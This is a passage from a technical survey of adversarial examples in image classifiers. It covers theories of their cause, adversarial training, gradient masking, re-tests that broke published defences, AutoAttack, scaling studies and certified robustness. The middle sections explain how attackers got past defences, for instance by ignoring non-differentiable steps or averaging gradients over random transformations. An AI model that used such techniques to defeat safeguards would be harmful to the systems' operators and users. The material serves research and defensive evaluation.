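Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. They attacked one network, then checked whether the attack also changed the outputs of four others, trained identically from different starting points. If the others' outputs barely changed, they counted the example as a bug in the attacked network. By their loosest threshold, 39.6 percent of successful attacks were bugs at a perturbation size of ε = 3/255, but only 0.2 percent were at 8/255. These shares are estimates because the method assumes that networks trained in the same way learn the same features, but they suggest that standard attacks at common perturbation sizes mainly manipulate features that several networks share.

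### High-dimensional geometry

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) argues that even a very low error rate can leave almost every input close to an error. It uses an artificial dataset of points on two concentric spheres, and the classifier has to decide which sphere a point came from. The paper proves an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error that depends on the error rate but not on the model. The networks trained in the study came close to this limit.

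The limit follows from how volume is distributed in many dimensions. On a sphere of radius 1 with n dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point is usually within a few multiples of 1/√n of zero. A classifier would have to gather its errors in a single cap of the sphere to keep them as far as possible from all other points. If the error rate is μ, the average distance to that cap is about z/√n, where z is the value a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ.

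With n = 500 and one error per thousand, z is 3.09 and the average distance to an error is about 0.14, while two random points are typically 1.41 apart. On this dataset, reducing the error rate a millionfold, to one in a billion, raises z to 6.0 and slightly less than doubles the average distance, to 0.27.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved similar limits in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* for data spread over a sphere or a cube, such as the cube of all possible pixel values. The guarantee weakens as the data become more concentrated. Real photographs probably occupy a tiny part of the cube, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, whereas random pixel values look like static. Their maximum density may therefore be so high that the theorem guarantees nothing. Counting pixels can also exaggerate the effective number of dimensions. Enlarging a picture by copying its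 pixels adds dimensions but no content, and it increases the distance between classes and the budget needed to cross between them by the same factor.

Figures from Crawford and colleagues suggest that geometry is not what limits the robustness of ordinary networks on CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained network misclassified more unaltered photographs than their ordinary one (12.2 against 5.9 percent), yet its robust accuracy at ε = 3/255 was far higher (83.2 against 3.7 percent). A geometric limit that tightens as errors increase would have allowed the ordinary network to be at least as robust as the adversarially trained one. The ordinary network was therefore far from any such limit, and its fragility must have another cause.

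### Too little data or too few parameters

A robust classifier may need more training examples than an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions, where each coordinate carries a little information about the class. One labelled example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but for a fixed L∞ perturbation budget, the number needed for a robust one grows roughly as √d, whatever the learning algorithm.

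Weights learned from one example include that example's random noise. On a new, unaltered input, the effects of this noise mostly cancel. An attacker can choose the sign of each change to the input so that the effects add up, as in the linear account. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise in the weights and therefore the attacker's advantage.

The theorem covers one artificial distribution. In another, with inputs close to black and white, rounding each input removed the need for extra examples. The amount of extra data that real images require therefore depends on their structure and on the model.

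Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked instead how many parameters a smooth model needs. Let n be the number of training examples, d the dimension of each, p the number of parameters, and L the steepest slope of the model, meaning the largest change in output per unit of L2 change in input. If the model fits noisy training labels more closely than the noise should allow, then

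L ≥ c·√(nd/p),

where c is a constant that depends on the noise and how closely the model fits it. Logarithmic factors are omitted, and inputs are scaled to a length of about 1.

The law relies on isoperimetry, the property of high-dimensional data that makes smooth functions nearly constant. On such data, a function with slope at most L usually stays within about L/√d of its average. Label noise has no pattern, so a function that fits it must move away from that average at many of the n points. The probability that one fixed function does this is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent only about eᵖ meaningfully different functions, so for one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

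CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training pictures of d = 3,072 numbers each. A model can in principle memorise the labels with about as many parameters as pictures. With p = 50,000 parameters, √(nd/p) is about 55. Bringing it down to 1 would take about 154 million parameters, so memorising the labels smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as just memorising them.

The law assumes isoperimetric data or a mixture of isoperimetric groups, noisy labels, and parameters of moderate size that affect the output smoothly. It does not apply if training stops before the model fits the noise, which is also how Nakkiran's network avoided fragility. L is the steepest slope anywhere, so a large value does not prove that most inputs are vulnerable. Enough parameters make a smooth fit possible, but training may still find a rough one.

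Bungert and colleagues summarise a related theorem by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić about networks built from rectified linear units. For any fixed architecture, there is a training set on which no network of that architecture is both accurate and stable, although a higher-dimensional network can be both. The training set is specially constructed, so the theorem does not show that the same is true of ordinary image collections.

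### Features that share directions inside the network

In superposition, a network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. For example, a layer with two dimensions can represent three features by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. Pushing the layer's activity one unit along one direction then changes the reading of each of the other two by −0.5. If the features rarely occur together, this interference does little harm on ordinary inputs. But an attacker can combine many small interferences to produce a large change in the feature that decides the answer.

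In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled the amount of superposition in artificial tasks and found that it was enough to create vulnerability. They present superposition as a complement to explanations based on data or architecture. Gorton and Lewis suggest that it may be the primary cause. In small artificial networks, they found that changing superposition changed robustness and that adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they report only the effect of adversarial training on superposition.

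It remains unclear whether superposition makes real image classifiers fragile, because adversarial training changes many other things in a network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora et al., 2026) reviews the evidence. In a toy model, vulnerability to alterations of up to a tenth of the average input size more than tripled as superposition formed. The review also cites a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and an estimate of the number of features per dimension. Nobody can count the features of a trained network directly, so such estimates depend on how researchers define a feature. A convincing test would be to reduce superposition in a large image classifier without adversarial training and measure whether robustness improves.

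### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

If models gain accuracy from non-robust features, removing those features might make the models less accurate. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95 percent of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus noise with variance 1, where η = 3/√d.

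Averaging the weak features gives the right answer 99.9 percent of the time. With d = 10,000, η is 0.03. An attacker who can change every input by 0.06 can therefore move each weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, and the same average is then right only 0.1 percent of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95 percent accurate with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this conflict holds for every classifier. If the strong feature is right with probability q, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δq/(1 − q). With q = 0.95 and 99 percent clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19 percent.

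The theorem depends strongly on how reliable the robust feature is. If that feature were right 99.9 percent of the time, the formula would give a value above 1 at 99 percent clean accuracy, and so set no limit. People can label most photographs in standard collections from visible features, so these collections may be closer to this case than to the original one. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a very similar artificial task in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although standard training finds one that is accurate but fragile.

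In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that images from different classes in four standard datasets differed by more than twice the usual perturbation budget, so a classifier could in principle label all of them correctly and robustly. A finite dataset cannot show that every future image will be as well separated, and the result does not show how to train such a classifier. Still, it suggests that the accuracy lost in adversarial training may come from limited data, models or training methods.

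### What more data and larger models would do

The explanations have different implications for scale. The table assumes ordinary training and additional data of the same kind.

| Explanation | More data | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Near-linear behaviour | Little help while the network stays nearly linear | Little help from size alone |
| Non-robust features | Little help, since the extra data contain the same faint patterns | Little help, since a larger model can learn them too |
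| High-dimensional geometry | Slow improvement as errors become rarer | Slow improvement as errors become rarer |
| Too little data | Improvement | No clear prediction |
| Too few parameters | More parameters needed for a smooth fit | Necessary, but not sufficient |
| Superposition | No clear prediction | Improvement if dimensions grow faster than features |

Schmidt and colleagues and Bubeck and Sellke address different questions about data, which is why their results seem to disagree. Extra examples can help a model learn the true rule more precisely, but they can also give it more noisy labels to memorise. A developer who enlarges the training set may therefore need to enlarge the model as well, or stop it from fitting the noise.

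Most of the explanations can be true together. Data can contain faint patterns that ordinary training rewards, and a nearly linear network can add up their effects while storing them in overlapping directions. A shortage of examples can add noise to the weights. The explanations conflict when one cause is claimed to be primary, as Goodfellow and colleagues did for linearity and Gorton and Lewis tentatively do for superposition. The fixed-list experiment rules out the view that all adversarial examples are arbitrary faults of one network, because a new network could not have learned to recognise ordinary photographs from such faults.

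Removing one cause can leave another in place. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that small changes to its parameters do not raise the loss much. The method made bugs rarer, but the average change per pixel value needed to manipulate the network's features stayed at 0.013, or about three brightness steps. An adversarially trained network required an average change of 0.051, or about thirteen steps.

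## Empirical robustness: adversarial training and the testing of defences

In adversarial training, developers alter the training inputs to raise the model's error, then train the model on the altered inputs. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still call it the most effective of the many defences proposed. The evidence for it is empirical, consisting of robust accuracies measured under particular attacks. For years, many published defences looked stronger than they were because they were tested against weak attacks.

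### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues instead asked for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum taken over all δ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change to each input that most increases the model's loss, and the developer solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep the loss low under those changes. If the maximum loss for a photograph is small enough, no allowed change can make the model misclassify it. In practice, the developer can only search for the maximum and may miss it, so adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, and proving robustness requires other methods.

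For the photographs in CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 out of 255 brightness steps, one training step went as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of photographs with their labels.
2. Move each photograph to a random point within the budget.
3. Hold the parameters fixed and run projected gradient descent for seven steps of size 2.
4. Compute the loss on the altered photographs, using the original labels, and find how it changes with each parameter.
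5. Change the parameters a little in the direction that lowers this loss.

The developer then discards the altered photographs, because they were the worst case only for the old parameters.

Changing the parameters in the fifth step also changes which δ is worst. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem justifies the step by showing that the slopes computed at the worst δ are also the slopes of the maximum itself. Real networks aren't perfectly smooth, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

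Adversarial training requires a strong attack and a large network. A network trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method at this budget learned to handle only the narrow set of alterations that the method produces, and had no robustness to projected gradient descent. Very small networks trained against the stronger attack put every picture in the same class, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

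A large network was 45.8 percent accurate under a 20-step attack and 56.1 percent accurate under one-step attacks, so testing with only one-step attacks would have overstated its robustness by about ten points. On handwritten digits, an easier task, the method kept accuracy at 89.3 percent under the strongest attack tried, even though the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale.

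### Training cost and clean accuracy

Most developers who do adversarial training on CIFAR-10 now use a ten-step attack. Each step needs a backward pass, so a training iteration takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

Adversarial training also usually lowers clean accuracy. In the 2017 experiments it fell from 95.2 to 87.3 percent, so the model made more than twice as many mistakes on unaltered photographs. In a safety-critical system, where attacks may be rare and ordinary inputs arrive constantly, the harm from these extra mistakes could outweigh the benefit of resisting attacks.

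A popular loss function called TRADES lets developers adjust the balance between robustness and clean accuracy. It adds the loss on the clean photograph to β times a penalty for answering differently on the altered one, so a larger β favours robustness over clean accuracy. Better data and larger models have also reduced the drop in clean accuracy, and the most robust network of Bartoldson and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 93.68 percent. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, confirms that the newest robust models come closer to ordinary accuracy than early ones did. The gap is still substantial, especially on harder collections such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Theorists disagree about whether some drop in accuracy is unavoidable.

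### Gradient masking

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss to find a small change to the input that makes the model err. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks fail even when such a change exists. Researchers call this gradient masking.

A hypothetical model takes a single input, a brightness of 0.50, which an attacker may change by up to 0.10. The model chooses between two classes and is wrong when the probability it gives the correct class falls below one half, which corresponds to a loss above 0.69. As a defence, the developer rounds the brightness to the nearest tenth before it reaches the model, hoping to remove small alterations.

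| Brightness after the attack | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss without rounding | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Loss with rounding | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Without rounding, the loss rises steadily with brightness, and an attack that starts at 0.50 and moves in steps of 0.02 reaches an error in three steps. With rounding, the loss rises in jumps and is flat between them. The slope at 0.50 is zero, so the attack never moves and the tester records a success for the defence. But rounding hardly changed the brightness at which errors begin, and 0.56 causes an error in both rows.

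An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get past it by running the full defended model to get its output but ignoring the rounding when computing slopes. The slope at 0.50 is then 10, as it is without the defence, and the attack proceeds to 0.56 as before.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed this trick into a general attack on defences that contain steps with no usable slope. They used different methods against two other kinds of defence. If a defence alters the input at random, the slope changes each time, so the attacker averages it over many random draws. If a defence passes the input through a long loop of computations, the slope can shrink to almost nothing or grow without limit, so the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

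They also listed symptoms that a tester can check for. An iterative attack should do better than a one-step attack, and an attacker with the parameters should do better than one without them. Random guesses within the budget should not find errors that the gradient attack missed. In the rounding example, random guesses would find such errors, since at least a quarter of the values between 0.40 and 0.60 cause one. Finally, an attack with an unlimited budget can replace the whole picture, so it is broken if it doesn't always succeed.

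### Defences that failed when re-tested

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, all said to resist attackers who know the model's parameters. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Four of the six, tested without added adversarial training, had 0 percent robust accuracy. The partly broken defence kept 55 percent robust accuracy on handwritten digits.

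Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on gradient masking. It achieved 47 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, in line with the original claim. The other, a variant of adversarial training, achieved only 15 percent, even though the perturbations allowed were about half as large.

Researchers responded by testing defences more carefully, using adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. Hardly any papers on defences included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and almost all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been published with an adaptive evaluation. They circumvented all 13, and in most cases could reduce the defended model's accuracy to that of an undefended one.

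Breaking these defences required no new techniques. The original evaluations often reused an attack that had beaten an older defence without adapting it to the new one. Others maximised a loss that was a poor measure of the attack's success, so even finding its maximum might not have made the model err. Several papers combined their defence with adversarial training, but many of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone.

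One of the 13 defences, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients by design. In each layer of the network, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs are largest, so the loss can jump abruptly and its gradient is a poor guide to inputs that cause errors. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker can then switch to methods that need only the model's scores or labels.

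The two studies together examined 22 defences and broke 20 of them at least partly. This rate may not hold for defences in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked theirs to illustrate different ideas. But every one had passed expert review, and Tramèr and colleagues did not drop any that proved hard to break. Athalye and colleagues also noted that an attacker has to find only one way past a defence, while its designer has to show that none exists.

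### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing an attack for each defence takes skill and time. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a standard minimum test, AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so a poor choice of settings cannot weaken the test. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that maximise different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth uses only the model's scores, so it is useful against defences that mask gradients.

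A photograph counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, because different attacks can succeed on different photographs. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40 of 100 photographs, and 25 of these are the same. Together they fool it on 55, so robust accuracy is 45 percent rather than the 60 percent measured with either attack alone.

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test more than 50 published models. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by an independent researcher, reports that robust accuracy was lower than originally claimed for all but one model, often by more than ten percentage points.

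Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, described in *RobustBench*. It had more than 120 defences by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy found by any known attack, since a later attack may lower the accuracy further.

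Weaker tests still give misleading results. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a small adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 with various add-on modules, including their own, A3, and an older one, CIFS, which suppresses the parts of a layer thought to carry non-robust features.

| Network | Clean | One step | 20 steps | 100 steps | AutoAttack |
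|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.0% | 57.0% | 49.1% | 47.5% | 44.3% |
| With CIFS | 80.6% | 57.3% | 51.3% | 49.5% | 43.7% |
| With A3 | 84.4% | 62.4% | 58.7% | 57.0% | 47.3% |

A3 improves robust accuracy by 9.5 points under the 20-step attack but by only 3.0 points under AutoAttack. CIFS looks helpful under the 20-step attack and slightly harmful under AutoAttack. These discrepancies appear when different kinds of attack are added, but not when the same attack is run for more steps, as the 100-step column shows.

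A fixed test can miss weaknesses in a defence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences they tested. Talluri describes a later attack that found more errors than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. He also discusses purification, a defence in which an image generator adds noise to the input and then removes it, ideally along with the attacker's pattern. In 2025, Kassis and colleagues found that its robustness collapsed once they computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the random noise. Earlier tests had got both steps wrong, although Athalye and colleagues had described these mistakes in 2018.

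### How robustness grows with scale

In 2023 the best published accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, was 71.07 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71 percent in 2024, a record at the time, although newer models may have passed it by late 2026. They also tried to estimate how high adversarial training could raise this accuracy.

CIFAR-10 is too small for this, so they used image generators to make many millions more training pictures. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated pictures each and fitted a formula to the results:

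L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of different training images. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The computing needed grows with N × D, so the formula shows how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger network and more data. For good generated data, the two should grow at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in computing should go into a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as much data.

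Earlier record holders had used networks that were too large for their data. With the same compute as a previous record holder, a network of 79 million parameters beat one of 267 million by about a point. This is good evidence that the formula works near the range in which it was fitted.

Its long-range forecast is less encouraging, because robust accuracy levels off near 90 percent even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. The record model took a little over 10²¹, nearly a billion times fewer, so the forecast is too long an extrapolation to be precise. It does suggest that more computing won't solve the problem without better methods.

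To see why accuracy might level off, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best model. On average they got about 64 percent right, about 25 points less than on the unaltered versions. If people got all the other test pictures right, their overall accuracy on the altered set would be 90.46 percent, close to the predicted plateau.

The researchers judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because they showed either nothing recognisable or clearly something other than their label. In 39 percent of these, most people and the network agreed on a class other than the label. The attack had changed the true answer, as with the handwritten 3 that came to look like a 7. A budget of 8/255 is apparently too large for some pictures this small, at least when the attack targets a robust network.

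Removing the invalid pictures raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49 percent and the human estimate to 96.46 percent. Invalid pictures therefore account for part of the shortfall, but a gap of about 17 points remains. The human estimate is also rough, because it comes from three people who worked on the study and were shown attacks computed against the network. Attacks computed against human vision might have fooled them more often.

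### More ordinary training data

Bartoldson and colleagues scaled up adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on more images is enough to make existing image models harder to fool. It compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks needed no access to the model and had no limit on how much they could change the pixels. They included coloured geometric masks laid over the image, inserted objects, noise and changes of artistic style.

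The researchers measured attack success, the share of correctly classified pictures that the model got wrong after the change. It fell by about 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data. Over the full 18,000-fold range of training data, their fitted line falls from about 36 to 23 percent. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a larger fall, of 13.4 points.

These figures don't separate the effect of more data from that of more parameters, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger. The quality of the data mattered too. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a carefully selected collection and failed on 10.3 percent of the altered pictures, while models trained on about 155 times as much data did slightly worse.

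The results can't be compared directly with those on CIFAR-10, because no attacker searched for the worst change to each image, and some of the changes resemble the effects of bad weather or a poor camera more than an attack. The results do suggest that collecting data can improve robustness to visible changes, though slowly and at great expense.

### Changes that training did not include

An adversarially trained model learns to resist the input changes its developers chose for training, but it can be much less robust to others, including larger changes of the same kind. The digit-recognition network that Mądry and colleagues trained against perturbations of up to ε = 0.3 did well up to that limit, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond it.

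Athalye and colleagues warned that training only on L∞ attacks gives limited robustness under other measures. Suppose a model is trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a picture by the full budget gives an L2 size of about 1.74. If an attacker instead changes a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, or 48 numbers, by 0.2 each, the L2 size is only about 1.39, but the L∞ size is more than six times the budget. The model has never seen anything like this patch during training.

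MultiRobustBench, a benchmark published in 2023, tests models against many kinds of change. As Talluri describes it, its developers attacked 16 defended models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When they scored each model by its worst result, accuracy was below random guessing. This is possible because a strong enough attack can reduce a model's accuracy to zero, while random guessing is unaffected. The result depends on how strong the strongest attacks were, so the models may still resist mild ones, but it shows that a good average can hide a complete failure. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, the worst result was 23.5 points below the average over several norms, though other researchers have yet to check that figure.

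Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar failure with visible changes. They retrained a standard network on pictures, half of which had geometric masks over them. The network then handled masks in new arrangements but not in new colours. In a separate test with ten easy classes, six human participants scored above 93 percent even with the most opaque masks.

A developer could add each input change to the training once it is discovered, but an attacker can choose one that the developer left out. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis on safety-critical systems, concludes that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform against real attackers.

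### Progress on an unsolved problem

The record on CIFAR-10 supports an optimistic reading. Robust accuracy rose from 45.8 percent in 2017 to 73.71 percent in 2024, and the true gain is probably slightly larger because the later model faced a stronger test. Clean accuracy also rose over this period, so developers did not sacrifice accuracy on ordinary pictures to gain robustness. AutoAttack is public and its settings are fixed, so others can check the results, which was not possible for most claims before 2020.

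Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, take a pessimistic view of the same history. They call robustness to small norm-bounded changes a "toy" problem and say that it remains largely unsolved after more than a decade, with many evaluations still lacking rigour. The test images measure 32 by 32 pixels and belong to ten classes, and the model's developers know in advance the exact limit on the attacker's changes, which they would not know with a real attacker.

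The pessimistic reading matters more for a safety engineer. The 2024 record-holding model still misclassifies more than a quarter of the images under attack, and an attacker can turn about one in five of its correct answers into wrong ones. Adversarial training is worth using because it makes attacks harder and has held up better than other defences when re-tested, but a system that has to be safe under attack cannot depend on it alone.

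Defences for language models and Go-playing programs have also looked strong at first and then failed under adaptive attacks. Rando and colleagues expect progress on language models to be even harder to measure. A tester can quickly check whether an image stays within 8/255 of the original, but no comparable rule defines which prompts an attacker may write or exactly which answers count as harmful.

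## Certified robustness: proofs about a model's behaviour

Robust accuracy depends on how well an attack searches, so a better attack may lower it. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within the budget alters a model's answer on a given input. A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof.

### "No attack was found" and "no attack exists"

An attack either finds a harmful change or fails to find one. A verifier has three possible results. It can produce a proof, or a counterexample (an allowed input that breaks the property), or it can run out of time. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right and for which a verifier has a proof. For any one model and budget,

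certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ robust accuracy.

The gap between the first and last figures consists of inputs for which testers have neither a proof nor an attack.

A failed search for counterexamples can be misleading, as a result from the annual competition for verifiers shows. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe a tool called SobolBox, which samples inputs, looks for extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if none of the extremes breaks it. On two small text classifiers with 30 inputs each, the organisers at first accepted 795 of these reports. After allowing for rounding differences of one millionth when checking counterexamples, they accepted only 413. SobolBox's developer openly describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound", meaning that they can claim a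 false property holds, which a sound verifier never does.

### Interval bounds

The simplest kind of proof carries a range of inputs through the network instead of a single input. Suppose an attacker can change one pixel, and let x be the change as a fraction of the budget, so that x lies between −1 and 1. A tiny network has two rectified linear units (ReLUs):

- a = max(0, x)
- b = max(0, −x)

Its score is s = 1.5 − a − b, and it outputs "runway clear" if s is positive. For the unaltered picture, x = 0 and s = 1.5.

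When x runs from −1 to 1, a and b each lie between 0 and 1. The lowest possible score therefore appears to be 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and the highest 1.5. Since this range includes negative values, interval bounds can't prove that the answer stays the same.

In fact it always does, because a + b equals the size of x, which is at most 1, so the score never falls below 0.5. To reach −0.5, a and b would both have to equal 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The interval calculation treats a and b as independent and so allows this impossible combination.

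The calculated range for s is twice as wide as the true one. If each of ten layers overestimated the width by a factor of two like this, the final range would be about a thousand times too wide. The bounds are still sound, because the true range always lies inside the calculated one. Calculating them takes only about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

Developers can also train a network to keep its intervals narrow, by including the interval's worst score in the loss. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024) combined this with adversarial training in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. On CIFAR-10 they reached a certified accuracy of about 35 percent at ε = 8/255, with a clean accuracy of about 53 percent. At 2/255 the figures were about 63 and 80 percent. Newer methods may do somewhat better, but the clean accuracy at 8/255 is about 40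 points below that of the record adversarially trained network. Training for certification therefore greatly reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, which a runway detector needs on every flight.

### Exact search and its complexity

A verifier can avoid the looseness by treating each state of a ReLU separately. A ReLU copies a positive input and outputs zero for a negative one. Both rules are linear, so fixing the state of every unit makes the whole network linear, and standard methods can then find its lowest score exactly.

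In the example, the verifier first checks the case where x is at least 0. Then a = x, b = 0 and s = 1.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. If x is at most 0, then a = 0, b = −x and s = 1.5 + x, which is also at least 0.5. The two cases cover every allowed input, so they prove that the answer cannot change.

Each additional unit can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid checking most of these, because many units cannot change state within the perturbation budget and many combinations are impossible, such as those that require x to be both positive and negative.

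*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but every known method for finding one or ruling one out takes exponential time in the worst case.

The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. In a puzzle called 3-SAT, each variable is true or false, and the question is whether some choice satisfies a whole list of clauses, such as "A or not B or C". The network has one input per variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. One ReLU can then check this clause:

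max(0, B − A − C).

The result is 1 if A and C are false and B is true, the only case that breaks the clause, and 0 otherwise. Additional units penalise inputs strictly between 0 and 1. An input that triggers none of these penalties is a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Few computer scientists believe this is possible.

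The theorem concerns the worst case, and many real questions are easier. The 2025 competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables, and three of the seven tools solved them all.

The leading tools now replace intervals with straight-line bounds that keep track of the input. For x between −1 and 1, the outputs of the two units satisfy

a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2.

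When the verifier adds these bounds, x cancels and a + b ≤ 1, so the score is at least 0.5. This proves the property without splitting it into cases. In larger networks, the lines leave some slack, so the verifier splits one unit into its two states, computes tighter lines for each, and sets aside any part where the lower bound on the score is positive. It keeps splitting the remaining parts until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. This method is called branch and bound.

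### Randomized smoothing

Interval bounds and exact search both require the network's parameters, but the method in Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) requires only its outputs. The developer adds different random noise to many copies of an image and runs the model on each one. The most common answer becomes the output of a new, "smoothed" classifier, and the certificate applies to that classifier, not to the original model.

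The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for every number in the image. With two classes, let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the more common answer. No change with an L2 size below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and changing the image moves the whole cloud. An attacker does best when a flat boundary separates the wrong answers from the correct ones. If a share p of the cloud lies on the correct side, that boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre. Under any arrangement, the attacker must therefore move the image at least that far before half the copies get the wrong answer.

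With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. That sounds large on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, but L2 adds up changes across the whole picture. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 numbers can alter each by only

1.16/√150,528 ≈ 0.003,

which is about three-quarters of one grey level out of 255. A strong change to a patch of only 4 by 4 pixels can also exceed the certified radius.

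Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it. If the model gives the same answer for 688 noisy copies in a row, p is at least 0.99 with 99.9 percent confidence. Certifying every picture from a camera that takes ten a second would then require nearly 7,000 runs of the model per second. The radius R grows slowly with more runs. Even 100,000 unanimous answers give an R of only about 3.8σ at the same confidence. Increasing σ can also enlarge R, but the added noise obscures the picture.

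The advantage of smoothing is that it works on models of any size. Cohen and colleagues certified correct classifications for 49 percent of ImageNet test pictures at an L2 budget of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71 percent in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* by using an image generator to remove the noise before passing the picture to an ordinary classifier. An L2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each colour value by about a third of a level on the 0 to 255 scale.

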